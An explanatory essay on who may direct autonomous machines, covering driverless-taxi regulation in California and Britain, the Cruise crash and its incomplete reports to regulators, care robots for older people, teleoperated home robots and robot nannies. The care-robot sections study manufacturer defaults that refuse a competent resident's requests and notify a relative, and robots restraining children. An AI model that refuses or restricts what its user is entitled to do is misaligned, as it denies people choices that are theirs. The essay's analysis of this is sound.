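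The notice is weaker than a traffic ticket in some ways. The law attaches no fine to it, does not presume that the car is unsafe and lets the manufacturer contest it. Its main purpose is to inform the DMV. The office of Assemblymember Phil Ting, who wrote the bill, said in *Public Safety To Improve When Autonomous Vehicles Operate On CA Streets* (2024) that the department could use the notices to adjust a company's permit after repeated problems.

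The rules announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gave the California DMV more precise powers to limit the size of a company's fleet, where and how fast its cars drive, and the weather in which they operate. Such a limit could cost a taxi company far more than a fine, and it also addresses the cause of the violation. If a car turns illegally because of its software, every other car with that software may do the same, so punishing one car at a time would make little sense.

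California can concentrate these duties on one company partly because it defines a manufacturer broadly, to include a company that fits autonomous technology to someone else's vehicle. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, does this with Jaguar cars, and it also runs the taxi service and arranges the remote support. The "operator" is the person in the driver's seat or, if that seat is empty, whoever causes the technology to engage. On a plain reading, that might be a passenger who taps a button to start the ride. Because the notice goes to the manufacturer, it can be issued without deciding who the operator was.

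### What remote staff can do

A driverless taxi sometimes needs human help. At confusing roadworks, for example, it can send a query to a remote assistant, who looks at the images from its cameras and says whether a lane is closed or suggests a route. The car's software continues to steer and brake. A remote driver, by contrast, drives the car herself from a distance.

The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* defines the two jobs separately. After companies complained that the department's draft definitions did not fit industry practice, it revised both to match those of the engineering body SAE. The new rules set training requirements for both jobs, and the department's *Order to Adopt* applies them to commercial services as well as tests.

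In February 2026 Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told the Senate Commerce Committee that the company's remote staff guide its cars but do not drive them, and that some of these staff work in the Philippines. Waymo later wrote to Senator Edward Markey that about 70 remote staff are on duty at any time for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars, which is one person for more than 40 cars. Nobody could watch that many continuously, so the staff mostly respond to help requests sent by the cars' software. Uber's test driver, by contrast, was supposed to notice a problem before the software detected it.

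Waymo's distinction between guiding and driving is reasonable, but the assistants still have some control. If one of them wrongly tells a car that a closed lane is open and the car enters it, her answer has changed what the car did. If she had only a few seconds and a poor camera view, it would be unfair to treat her like a careless driver, but it would be just as misleading to say that the software acted alone.

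Staff overseas may also be harder for investigators to reach. Once the relevant part of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act is in force, the transport secretary will be able to require a company to take all reasonable steps to produce a worker for interview, even if that person has no other connection with the UK.

The California law recorded by AGORA requires a manufacturer to answer emergency calls from police, firefighters and dispatchers within 30 seconds. The person who answers must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. Because the law lists these as alternatives, a company can apparently comply without being able to steer its cars remotely. Officials can also tell a manufacturer to keep its cars out of an area, and the manufacturer must send that instruction to its fleet within two minutes.

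This gives a firefighter a recognised right to direct a car that belongs to someone else. Asimov's law of obedience could not have distinguished her order from a passer-by's. She still depends on the manufacturer to put the order into effect. Thirty seconds is a short wait when a taxi is blocking a fire engine, but too long if the taxi is about to run somebody over.

### What Cruise left out

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side collision, and the taxi pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

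A car should normally pull over after a collision, but the Cruise crash showed that pulling over can itself cause harm if the car has misunderstood its surroundings. That risk is also relevant in Britain, where ministers will have to require a car to "deal safely" with a driver who does not respond.

Cruise staff met officials the next day. The DMV later said Cruise had shown it a video that ended at the first stop, and that it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise maintained that it had played the full video. The DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, citing the safety of its cars and misrepresentation. In January 2024, Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise had hired to investigate, reported that employees had known about the dragging before the meetings but had relied on the video to show it, and that a poor internet connection may have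 prevented officials from seeing the video properly.

Cruise's written report to the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), also omitted the dragging. In November 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. It had already agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to a state regulator. The agreement with prosecutors allowed the company to avoid a trial if it kept to the terms.

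The DMV had the authority to suspend Cruise's permits from the beginning, but for the first weeks it didn't know a fact that Cruise employees had learned within hours. After an ordinary crash, a police officer can question the driver and witnesses. When a car has no driver, the best account of what happened may come from its cameras and logs, which belong to the company under investigation. The same was true of Starship's telemetry after the Tallinn crash.

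California has since widened its reporting requirements, but its regulator, the DMV, still relies on manufacturers for information. It learns of a police notice from the company that received it. Companies applying for a permit must describe a "safety case", a structured argument that their cars are safe. In response to the companies' comments, the DMV asked only for a description of how the evidence supports the argument, because it thought the full evidence might be too technical and voluminous. That is understandable for a department with limited staff, but it makes a weakness in the data harder to find. State law also requires a recorder to preserve sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, but sets no minimum for the period afterwards, when the Cruise taxi dragged the woman.

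British officials have the same difficulty. The Department for Transport argues that automated cars can outperform average drivers, citing Waymo's own peer-reviewed research, which found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries over 56.7 million miles. It also cites a study of insurance claims based partly on Waymo's data. The company's involvement does not make the findings wrong, and the department acknowledges that they concern only one operator. But the London Assembly Transport Committee was not convinced that results from American cities would apply in London.

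The British Act goes further than a fine and makes it a crime for a company to give the government false or misleading safety information, or to fail to provide information it must, unless it took all reasonable precautions. A senior manager who consents to this also commits the crime. The individual whom the company nominated as responsible for the information may be guilty too, unless that person took all reasonable precautions. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 14 if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone. These offences were not yet in force in June 2026.

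### Congress and the states

American federal law mainly governs how manufacturers build vehicles, while the states license drivers and write traffic rules. Automated driving blurs this division because the software is both part of the vehicle and its driver. California's law states that NHTSA's regulations override it where they conflict.

Congress has tried to clarify the rules for self-driving cars. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2017, but a companion bill stalled in the Senate. In February 2026 a House subcommittee narrowly approved the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, which would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case and limit the states' power to set their own standards for automated driving. It would also raise the limit on vehicles that do not meet federal standards written for human drivers, from 2,500 to 90,000 a year for each manufacturer. At that stage the bill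 was not law, and companies still had to follow rules that varied by state, alongside the general federal law on vehicle safety.

A national standard would spare companies from redesigning their cars for each state. It would also make a federal mistake more harmful, because California might no longer be able to correct it within its borders.

### Payment and blame

| | Car with a user-in-charge in Britain, once the Act is in force | Driverless vehicle in Germany | Driverless taxi in California |
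|---|---|---|---|
| Who can give it orders? | The user-in-charge; police, through the car's equipment | The keeper, who sends it out; the technical supervisor, who approves manoeuvres | The passenger, who chooses a destination; remote staff; emergency officials, through the company |
| Who can stop it? | The user-in-charge | The technical supervisor | Remote staff; officials with access to an override |
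| Who sets its limits? | The company, within an authorisation from the transport secretary | The manufacturer, within federal law and an approved operating area | The manufacturer, within a DMV permit and federal safety rules |
| Who answers afterwards? | The insurer pays first; the company faces sanctions; a user who ignored a transition demand may face prosecution | The keeper and its insurer; the supervisor and manufacturer for breaches of their own duties | The manufacturer, which must show that it can pay damages and may lose its permit |

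Supporters can argue that these laws close Andreas Matthias's responsibility gap by making a named company responsible for a car's mistakes, whether or not it could have predicted them. The company is a sensible choice because it profits from the cars, can insure itself and can change every car. An injured pedestrian gets compensation without having to identify a careless engineer.

John Danaher replies that this closes only the gap in compensation. Suppose a car cuts across a cyclist and kills her. If a careless human was driving, a British court could send him to prison. If an authorised car was driving itself, the same manoeuvre is a traffic infraction by the vehicle, and the company can be fined or ordered to improve its software. The cyclist's family may feel that this treats her death as a regulatory matter.

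Danaher is right about this, but the British Act retains some personal blame, since managers can be imprisoned for hiding risks. It seems fair to blame them for this, because a manager can decide whether to tell the regulator about a known fault even if he can't predict what the software will do at a particular junction.

A company that discloses everything is a harder case. If a manufacturer reported a choice like Uber's one-second delay on emergency braking, the transport secretary authorised the car, and the delay then contributed to a death, nobody would have concealed anything. General offences such as corporate manslaughter would still apply, but prosecutors would have to prove a gross failure in a decision the government had approved. The transport secretary might have to defend the decision in Parliament, which is a form of accountability but not a punishment.

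Sebastian Köhler would call the death an accident if everyone had taken due care, and the family would need to know whether everyone had. The British Act provides for inspectors who can investigate a crash, seize evidence and report their findings. The inspectors may not express an opinion on blame, although a reader could infer it from their findings. The Act lets ministers decide whether to publish these reports and whether a court may use them.

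## Whose orders should a care robot for older people follow?

A care robot may share a room with someone for years, whereas a driverless taxi carries its passenger for perhaps half an hour. The person the robot protects often also gives it orders, but her nurse, her family and the manufacturer may each want it to do something else.

Suppose Margaret, who is 84, lives in a care home and finds walking difficult. She has a weak heart, so a nurse has put her on a low-salt diet and told everyone not to give her salty food. Margaret understands the risk, but she asks the robot in her room to fetch a packet of crisps from the kitchen. Her daughter Helen, who pays for the robot, wants it to stick to the diet. The manufacturer set the robot to refuse requests for any food that conflicts with a resident's medical record and to notify the person who pays, and nobody at the home has changed this default.

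### Four ways to settle it

If the robot follows Margaret's order, she gets what any other competent adult can get by walking to the kitchen. One packet will probably do little harm, but a packet every evening might put her in hospital, and the staff would have more work when she came back.

If the robot follows the nurse's order, it refuses to fetch Margaret the crisps. The nurse knows better than Margaret what salt does to a weak heart, but not how much the crisps matter to her. Without a robot, the nurse could advise Margaret and decline to fetch the crisps, but Margaret could still ask a visitor. A robot that treats the nurse's advice as a command makes that advice harder to ignore.

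How much the robot's refusal hinders Margaret depends on what she can do by herself. *Robot carers, ethics, and older people* (Sorell and Draper, 2014) distinguishes autonomy, which is choosing for oneself and acting on the choice, from independence, which is being able to do so without other people's consent, help or resources. Because Margaret can't walk to the kitchen, the robot's refusal may prevent her from acting on her choice rather than just inconvenience her.

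Helen claims authority over the robot because she pays for it. She is entitled to stop paying, but not to decide how Margaret uses it, just as a daughter who pays her mother's telephone bill does not get to choose whom her mother calls. Helen may still have a good deal of control, because Margaret might give up the crisps for fear of losing the robot.

The manufacturer's default applies to every resident whose carers have not changed it. The engineers who chose it never met Margaret, and they had reason to be cautious, since a company is more likely to be sued over a heart attack than over a disappointing evening. The default also sends Helen information that her mother may prefer to keep private.

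### What owners, carers and older people prefer

The Open Roboethics Initiative, which had polled people on the tunnel problem, asked readers of the same website about a similar conflict. In Robohub's *Should ownership influence the decision-making of a care robot?* (2015), it pointed out that a patient, a hospital or a worried relative might have bought the robot. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports the results from 325 responses.

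Respondents considered two patients. Emma, 68, is an alcoholic who cannot fetch things for herself and whose doctor has advised her to stop drinking. Jack, 42, is severely obese, cannot move his right side after a stroke, and wants junk food. In both cases, more than three-quarters of respondents thought the robot should obey at least sometimes if the patient owned it, but fewer than half thought so if someone else did. Among those who thought it should always obey a patient who owned it, almost half thought it should never obey one who didn't. Yet when the think tank asked directly whether ownership should matter, respondents split evenly.

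The respondents were volunteers, so the percentages are weak evidence of what the public thinks. Respondents may also have taken ownership to mean more than property rights. They may have seen a hospital's robot as part of a treatment the patient had accepted, and a robot she bought herself as a household appliance. A hospital can reasonably decline to have its equipment fetch whisky, just as a nurse can decline to fetch it. But that reason depends on the hospital's role, so it would not give a relative the same right just for having paid for the robot.

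In *Designing for Caregiving*, Stegner and Mutlu (2022) observed and interviewed caregivers, the people who would work beside such robots, at one senior living facility in the Midwestern United States in August and September 2021. Seven caregivers took part, all women. Five gave interviews, in which they sketched a robot that could help them and discussed pictures of existing robots.

All but one of the caregivers wanted the robot to follow a hierarchy of authority. One caregiver suggested a nurse manager should program its priorities, but that it should also respond to caregivers' needs as they arose. She wanted a staff member to double-check meals for residents on special diets, such as low-salt diets. Another caregiver remembered a resident who had asked for somebody to kill her, and said a robot should not do everything people ask.

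The sample is very small, and none of the interviewees had any experience with real robots. Stegner and Mutlu did not interview residents, who might have drawn the hierarchy differently. The caregivers expected residents to give the robot orders too. They also explained that they learned residents' preferences over time, such as which blankets someone likes and in what order, and that nobody writes these in the medical record. A robot that relied on the record would have information about Margaret's diet, but not about crisps in front of the television being the best part of her day.

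Older people themselves took part in a larger study for ACCOMPANY, a European project that adapted the Care-O-bot, a mobile robot with an arm, for people living alone. Draper and Sorell (2016), in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, report on 21 focus groups in which 123 older people, relatives and professional carers in France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom discussed four invented cases.

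Bedaf, Draper and colleagues (2016), in *Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey*, analysed group discussions of the case of Marie, who is 78 and has leg ulcers that will heal better if she moves around. Her nurse wants her to walk to the kitchen with the robot, but she sends it to fetch water instead. Participants in all three kinds of group favoured compromise or persuasion, and most thought that Marie should have the final say if these failed. Some professional carers disagreed, mostly when safety was at stake. Some participants worried that Marie would become dehydrated if the robot refused to bring her a drink.

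The groups were stricter about Louis, a 75-year-old who falls about once a week. He once lay on the floor for several hours and developed a bladder infection, but he does not want the robot to alert his daughters-in-law. The predominant view in every group was that the robot should call for help whether he liked it or not. They would let him choose whom it called and, within limits, how long it waited, so that he had time to get up by himself.

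Draper and Sorell had already argued that autonomy should come first when they wrote cases to test that view and searched the transcripts for their own list of values. They acknowledge that their choice of cases almost certainly biased the results. This makes the finding about Louis more convincing, because it led them to conclude that safety might matter more than they had supposed.

### The freedom to risk a fall

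Sorell and Draper argue for older people's autonomy by comparing them with younger adults. A forty-year-old may make unwise decisions about food, money or lovers without her family's permission, even if she depends on them for meals and laundry. Treating an older person differently requires showing that something about her age makes her less able to run her own life. Being slow or unsteady doesn't, and neither does ordinary forgetfulness, since nobody takes over a forgetful forty-year-old's decisions. An older person who can still make decisions should therefore keep the right to make unwise ones.

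They conclude that a robot should normally put its user's orders above a visitor's, and that relatives who want to veto her decisions bear the burden of proof. She may prefer a week of bruises to sitting still or using a walking frame, so she should be able to switch off the robot's reminders about the frame. If a tap floods the bathroom, the robot can turn off the water but should then ask her, not an outsider, what to do next.

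In Robohub's *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines* (2017), Sorell points out that Asimov's First Law, which forbids letting people come to harm, would make a robot stop its owner from taking a steep walk. Sorell thinks the robot should neither stop her nor tell anyone, as long as her decision leads only to minor injury.

Nobody knows before a walk whether it will end in a bruise or a broken hip. If a care robot may defer only when serious injury is impossible, it can hardly ever defer to a frail person. It makes more sense to ask whether the person understands that she might break her hip and wants to go anyway, which is reasoning people accept for younger adults who ski.

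Sorell and Draper allow exceptions. A robot should abandon a task if the user collapses. A lifting robot should also refuse if she asks it to drop her from a balcony, because it could not normally tell whether she was competent to make that decision. That reason may justify refusing harmless requests too, since the robot cannot tell whether Margaret is competent to ask for crisps either. The two requests differ in how much harm a mistake would do. If the robot wrongly brings crisps to a confused resident, the staff can put things right the next day.

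Emma's whisky falls between the two. Sorell and Draper mention excessive eating, drinking and smoking as intermediate cases but give no rule for them. An addict's wish for a drink may conflict with her settled wish to stop. If Emma, while sober, has asked the robot to refuse her, there is a much better reason for it to refuse than if only her doctor has asked.

### When a robot presses or overrules

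The best argument for overruling people is also based on their autonomy. Jenkins and Draper (2015) conclude that it can be right to limit an older person's autonomy in the short term to protect it in the longer term. If the robot always fetches Marie's water, she may lose the strength to walk, which would leave her with fewer choices. Bedaf and colleagues acknowledge this drawback of the focus groups' preference for obedience.

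This reasoning is strongest when the loss is likely and hard to reverse, and the person herself wants to avoid it. It explains why patients tolerate a pushy physiotherapist. Without those conditions, it would justify taking cigarettes from a thirty-year-old. Margaret's crisps might shorten her life, but so might many foods that younger adults eat every day.

Carers have their own interests. After Louis's infection, his daughters-in-law took turns staying with him during the day until he recovered. A professional carer in one of the British groups would have told him that accepting the alerts was the least he could do if he wanted support at home. This seems fair, because carers can decide how much of their time to give. But that right does not entitle them to control the rest of his life, and participants generally thought that relatives had no right to stop him gambling merely to protect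 their inheritance.

Many participants assumed that the user had agreed to the robot's rules before it arrived. A Dutch participant said that Marie had to accept what the robot did because "You have chosen yourself to have that thing in your house." Draper and Sorell build on this idea by proposing that the organisation supplying the robot explain what the robot can do, agree with the user on its purposes and on who may see its data, and let her try living with it. If she later kept ignoring the agreement, the organisation would discuss the evidence with her before considering taking the robot away.

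An agreement is a better basis for the robot's limits than Helen's payments or the manufacturer's default. But it has little moral force if Margaret's only alternative was an institution she dreaded. And a competent adult who agreed to a low-salt diet in March can change her mind in September, just as she could with a human carer.

A robot may also pressure someone without refusing her anything. The focus groups accepted persuasion but doubted that a robot would be good at it, and some worried that it would wear people down because it never gets tired. Formosa (2021), in *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, distinguishes prompts that encourage someone to think from those that influence her without her noticing. If the robot tells Margaret once how much salt the crisps contain, she can weigh the information, whereas a sad face exploits her tendency to treat the robot as a companion with feelings.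 The Care-O-bot project was developing an "empathic mask" on the robot's tablet that could display worry or displeasure. Sorell and Draper defend the mask as a way to keep up an isolated person's social skills, but a manufacturer could also use it to make her feel guilty about what she eats.

Formosa describes three kinds of design, which roughly correspond to having the user in, on or out of the loop:

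| Design | How it works | With Margaret's crisps |
|---|---|---|
| Opt in | The robot acts only if the user asks | It warns her about salt only if she has requested warnings |
| Opt out | It acts unless the user stops it | It tells the nurse about the crisps unless she says no |
| No way out | The user cannot stop it | It refuses the crisps or notifies Helen, whatever she says |

His example of an opt-out design is a robot that calls the emergency services after a fall unless its user cancels the call within ten seconds. This suits falls well, since an unconscious user cannot cancel. It would not have helped Louis if he had cancelled the call and then found that he could not get up. The robot could ask him again every ten minutes, which would respect his first answer without treating it as final.

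Formosa argues that a robot's autonomy need not reduce its user's autonomy. He imagines Sally, who cannot move around by herself and wants tea while she reads. If she had to steer the robot across the room by remote control, she would have more control over it but could not read. If the robot chooses its own route, she can keep reading while it brings the tea. A robot may also strengthen the skills and confidence that people need to make decisions, and help them choose in line with their own values.

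He describes five ways a robot can do the opposite. It may take over decisions that matter, let its user's skills decline, manipulate or watch her so that her choices are less her own, leave her dependent on a company, or treat her with disrespect. The same robot could help Margaret in one way and harm her in another. At the American facility, small requests often waited while caregivers handled more urgent ones, so a robot that fetched things at once would give residents more control over their evenings. But if it also reported every snack, Margaret might stop asking for them.

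### If Margaret has dementia

The case for obeying Margaret depends on her understanding the risk, which dementia may prevent. A diagnosis alone does not show whether she understands it, because someone who can no longer manage a bank account may still understand that salt is bad for her heart. She may also understand it better in the morning than at night.

Sorell and Draper limit their argument to people who have the capacity to decide. The relatives in the focus groups also thought it less important to let people with cognitive impairments make their own decisions, and the professionals made a similar distinction. If Margaret cannot weigh this decision, somebody else has to make it for her, but not necessarily by following the nurse's rule. If salt leaves Margaret frightened and short of breath, the nurse has a strong case. If she has only months to live and few pleasures left, the diet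 may do her more harm than good. Helen now deserves to be heard because she knows what her mother used to care about, regardless of who pays for the robot.

Some family carers would like the robot to enforce such decisions. *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz, 2020) describes an earlier study in which informal carers of people with dementia wanted robots to act as neutral third parties and make the person take medication, exercise or stop eating unhealthy things. The carers wanted this because they found it painful to restrict someone they loved. But a robot that enforces Helen's decision isn't neutral, and it may keep Margaret from knowing who made the decision and whom she could ask to change it.

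The stakes are higher when a robot restricts someone's movements. Li (2022), in *Reconceptualizing Autonomy in Elderly Care in the Robot Era*, considers a robot that, for its user's own safety, stops her from leaving a building. It might save a confused resident from walking into traffic, but would wrongly confine one whom the staff had misjudged.

Somebody also has to decide when the robot's role should grow. *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues, 2024) describes a medication robot that only gives spoken reminders to some people but may have to do more for those with dementia, such as moving through the house. Its role might also change as a person's condition gets worse. The software should not make this change by itself. If Margaret asks for crisps three times in an hour, she may have forgotten the first two refusals, or she may be insisting.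 A member of staff who knows her should decide, record the reason and review the decision regularly.

| | Margaret can make the decision | Dementia prevents her from making it |
|---|---|---|
| Who should be able to give the robot orders? | Margaret first, then the staff | Margaret, within limits that the staff set |
| Who should be able to stop it? | Margaret, or anyone nearby who sees a danger | The same people |
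| Who should set its limits? | Margaret and the home, in an agreement she can change | The home, after consulting Margaret and those who know her |
| Who should answer for harm? | The home and the manufacturer for their own mistakes; Margaret accepts the risk of eating salt | The home for the limits it chose; the manufacturer for defects |

### The manufacturer's staff in the bedroom

Manufacturers influence what home robots do through default settings, and some also let their employees take control from a distance. NEO, a humanoid robot from the Norwegian-American company 1X, is designed for household chores and not specifically for care, but an older person or her family could buy one for the same reasons as a care robot. Mielnik (2026) reports in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* that NEO was due to reach American homes at the end of 2026, for $20,000 or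 $499 a month, and that operators will control it at first, which has raised doubts about privacy. *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an article in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, describes the robot as already on sale in October but controlled by a person in a virtual-reality headset.

Remote staff are part of 1X's business model for its home robot NEO. 钟 (2026), in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*, explains that AI handles some tasks and human operators handle the rest, while the company collects data in people's homes to improve the software. In a video of the robot's hands, engineers had programmed some of the movements in advance or controlled them live. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, writes that NEO needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

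When 1X began taking customer orders in October 2025, its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said that operators would not take control of a robot without the owner's approval. The company also said that owners could declare parts of the home off limits and have the software blur people in the operator's view. These protections are sensible, but an operator still has to see what she is working on, so if she fetches pills from a bathroom cabinet, she will see what else is in it. She can do much more than the remote staff who advise driverless taxis, because she moves the robot's arms herself.

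Other people in the room may also not have consented to a session that the owner approved. If Helen bought such a robot for her mother, Helen might approve a session in Margaret's bedroom. A visiting nurse or a neighbour might not know that a stranger was watching. Some of the professional carers in Draper and Sorell's study disliked the idea that a robot could record their work, even without a person watching through its cameras. The person being cared for should approve each session herself if she can, and everyone present should be able to see when a session begins and how to end it.

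Draper and Sorell suggest that a robot might invade privacy less than a human carer, because it isn't curious and doesn't judge what it sees. That advantage disappears if an employee may be looking through its cameras. But an employee might notice that Margaret is frightened or joking, which the software would miss.

A remote operator who receives Margaret's request for crisps can understand it, but she will probably follow her employer's instructions, which Margaret has never read. The manufacturer is then also an operator, and Margaret may not know that a person turned her down. Reinmund and colleagues ask who should be held accountable if control over a robot may shift unexpectedly. If the robot spilled hot tea on Margaret, a record of each change of control would at least show who or what was moving its arm.

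Formosa points out that people who depend on such a robot also depend on a company that seeks profit. He gives the example of a software update that makes the robot less helpful to its user. A company can also stop supporting a robot, as happened with the children's companion Moxie. Either could leave Margaret unable to fetch things for herself, even if nobody had decided to take that ability away.

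### What the law requires

Laws on care already settle much of the dispute between Margaret, the nurse and Helen, although lawmakers did not write them with robots in mind. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that an adult can make her own decisions and does not treat an unwise decision as proof that she can't. If she lacks the capacity to make a particular decision, whoever makes it for her must act in her best interests and consider less restrictive options. Paying for the robot gives Helen no power over her mother's diet. Margaret could appoint her as an attorney for health and welfare, but Helen could use that power only for decisions that Margaret was unable to make.

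From January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, replaces a 2006 directive. It requires manufacturers to assess and reduce the risks of their machines before sale. If a machine's behaviour can evolve after it leaves the factory, its control system must keep it within its defined task and movement space. Where relevant, the machine must also communicate what it is going to do, and why, in a way its operators can understand. Manufacturers must consider the psychological stress that working closely with a machine may cause, as well as the danger of a collision.

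The regulation also affects who can change the robot's limits. A business takes on the manufacturer's duties for a modification if it makes the change after sale, the manufacturer did not plan for it, and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk so that the machine needs significant new protective measures. A care home can use the settings that came with the robot without taking on these duties, but it has good reason to be wary of reprogramming it. The manufacturer therefore has considerable influence over which choices the home can offer its residents.

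The regulation won't cover every care robot, because it excludes some electrical household appliances that other safety laws cover. A robot that its manufacturer intends for diagnosing or treating illness may also have to meet the stricter rules on medical devices. None of these product laws determines whether a resident's orders take priority over a nurse's. A robot could meet every safety requirement for carrying a packet of crisps down a corridor and still be set by default to refuse Margaret the crisps and to send her daughter, Helen, a message. The law on care would govern the refusal. The message would fall under data protection law, which gives health information special protection and would require the companies handling it to justify sending it to Helen.

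## Robots that give children instructions

Margaret can insist on her crisps because she is a competent adult. A six-year-old has no such right against the person looking after him, who may tell him to put down the matches or go to bed without his agreement. A robot may therefore give him orders that he has no right to refuse, if someone with authority over him has put it in charge of him.

### From watching to restraining

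Companies in Japan and South Korea were developing robot "nannies" for preschool children when Noel and Amanda Sharkey published *The crying shame of robot nannies* (2010). One, NEC's PaPeRo, sent pictures of a child to her parent's phone or computer, and the parent could steer the robot to find her if she moved out of sight. The Sharkeys pointed out that this saves little time if the parent has to keep watching the screen. To be worth buying, a childcare robot would have to work by itself and call an adult only in unusual circumstances.

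The Sharkeys describe how a robot's duty to prevent harm could grow into control. At first, the robot alerts an adult when the child leaves a permitted area. Later it warns the child directly, for instance when she climbs on the furniture to jump off. If its software can predict an accident, its designers may also let it take matches from her hand or hold her back. It would be hard to object if she was about to run into heavy traffic. But similar reasoning might allow a robot to take away her doughnuts to stop her becoming obese. They call this a slippery slope towards "authoritarian robotics".

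A manufacturer or legislature could reasonably permit a robot to restrain a child briefly against immediate and serious danger, and forbid restraint otherwise. The traffic could kill the child within seconds, leaving no time to ask her parents, and holding her back by mistake would usually just annoy her. The doughnuts would take years to harm her, so her parents can decide about them later. However, this rule would still require someone to trust the robot's sensors and software to recognise danger, which is the Sharkeys' other objection. If the software mistook a game of chase for a dash into the road, the robot would grab a child who was safe, and a grip strong enough to stop her running could injure her.

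### Attachment

The Sharkeys worry most about attachment, the lasting emotional tie between a young child and her main carer. Psychologists have found that a secure attachment depends on the carer noticing the child's signals and responding promptly and appropriately. Software may be able to recognise that a child is crying, but a good carer responds to the reason, because a child who has lost a toy needs different treatment from one who has been abused.

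Small children also look to their carers to learn what is dangerous. In one experiment, ten-month-old babies reached what looked like a sheer drop, covered with a transparent panel. They crawled on towards a toy if their mothers smiled and nodded, and backed away if their mothers looked fearful. Engineers could make a robot smile or frown, but its software would have to predict what the child was about to do and assess whether that was sensible for this particular child. Giving a child good instructions therefore takes much of the same understanding as forming a secure attachment with her.

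Children become fond of robots even without this understanding. In a study the Sharkeys cite, preschoolers mistreated a stuffed dog 184 times but Sony's robot dog AIBO only 39 times. In another, 60 children aged five to thirteen met two robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. When one of the robots failed to speak, children said it was deaf, shy or asleep, and seeing how the machines worked did not seem to change their view of them. Children might also make excuses for a robot that gives them a bad order.

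The evidence that robot care would damage children is indirect, because running the experiment would be unethical. The Sharkeys draw on studies of Romanian orphanages, where neglected children had much poorer intellectual development than children in families. They also cite Harry Harlow's experiments on baby monkeys, which clung to a cloth-covered dummy for comfort but grew up rocking and clutching themselves. Both involve extreme deprivation, so they are relevant to a child raised almost entirely by robots but much less relevant to one who spends an hour with a robot after school. The Sharkeys accept that a couple of hours a day with a robot would probably do no more harm than watching television.

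### A supplement to parents

Nearly all the other researchers who replied in the same issue of the journal agreed that robots should not raise children alone, but several thought this use was unlikely. Bryson, in *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage*, expects robots to complement human care, because someone responsible will always have to be near enough to handle emergencies. Robots may change how much attention that person can give to other things, or how many children she can manage.

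Bryson has a different worry, that some children may come to prefer robots to their parents and friends because robots are more predictable. The social psychologist Konrad Maj, who co-wrote a 2025 study of obedience during tedious tasks, has a similar concern about home robots that are always available and understanding. "People are not so well-matched," he says on SWPS University's website.

In their response *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2010) accept that robots are more likely to enter homes as helpers than as replacements for parents, but they think the helper's role will then expand. They take this idea from the philosopher Blay Whitby, who imagines parents at first limiting the time their child spends alone with the robot, then gradually relaxing the limit under the pressure of long working hours.

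A robot can supplement an adult's supervision or replace it, depending on where the adult is. If it reads a child a story while her father cooks in the next room, he is still in charge. If he goes out, the robot is the only thing in the flat that can tell her what to do. A design that is harmless while he is home may be dangerous when he is out, and the manufacturer cannot be sure which situation it is designing for.

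Bryson predicts that manufacturers will avoid liability by selling these robots as toys or monitoring devices, with disclaimers that they do not replace supervision. Parents would then bear all legal liability except for manufacturing errors, such as parts that come off and choke a child. Jones (2018) reports in *Concerning the Apperception of Robot-Assisted Childcare* that the industry responded to psychologists' concerns by rebranding childcare robots as companions for children or home robots for families. Bryson was therefore largely right about the labels, but a robot sold as a companion can still tell a child to stay in her room.

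The commentators also disagreed about how far lawmakers should interfere with parents. Whitby's *Oversold, unregulated, and unethical* supports the Sharkeys' call for regulation. By the Sharkeys' account, Javier Movellan, whose team had put a robot in a day care centre for five months, seemed to find the suggestion insulting to parents and teachers. The Sharkeys reply that most parents want the best for their children, but that laws have greatly reduced cruelty and harsh child labour that parents knew about. This is a good answer to the claim that families should always be left alone, but it does not show that robots need special rules beyond the existing law on neglect.

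### Three robots and a line

Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, tested whether robots can influence children's answers to an easy question. They repeated an experiment that the psychologist Solomon Asch devised in the 1950s. A participant sees a line and says which of three others has the same length. Several other people, who secretly work for the experimenter, answer first. In 12 of the 18 rounds they all give the same wrong answer. Asch's participants, all male students, went along with the group in about a third of those rounds.

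Vollmer and colleagues replaced the group with three Nao robots, each 58 centimetres tall, which they called Snap, Crackle and Pop. The robots looked at the screen, gave their answers aloud and occasionally turned to look at the participant. For comparison, 20 adults and 21 children did the task without a group.

| Participants | Who answered first | Number tested | Accuracy when the group was wrong, compared with participants tested alone | Wrong answers that matched the group's |
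|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, 18 to 69 | Three people | 20 | Significantly lower | 83% |
| Adults, 18 to 69 | Three robots | 20 | No significant difference | Not reported |
| Children, 7 to 9 | Three robots | 22 | Significantly lower | 74% |

In the six rounds in which the robots answered correctly, the children did about as well as those tested alone, so it is unlikely that the robots merely distracted them.

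The 74 per cent of mistakes that matched the robots' answer may include some that matched by chance. Each round had two wrong answers, so if both were equally tempting, a child who ignored the robots and made a mistake would still match them about half the time. On that assumption, about 26 per cent of the mistakes matched by chance, the same share as did not match, and copying explains the remaining half or so.

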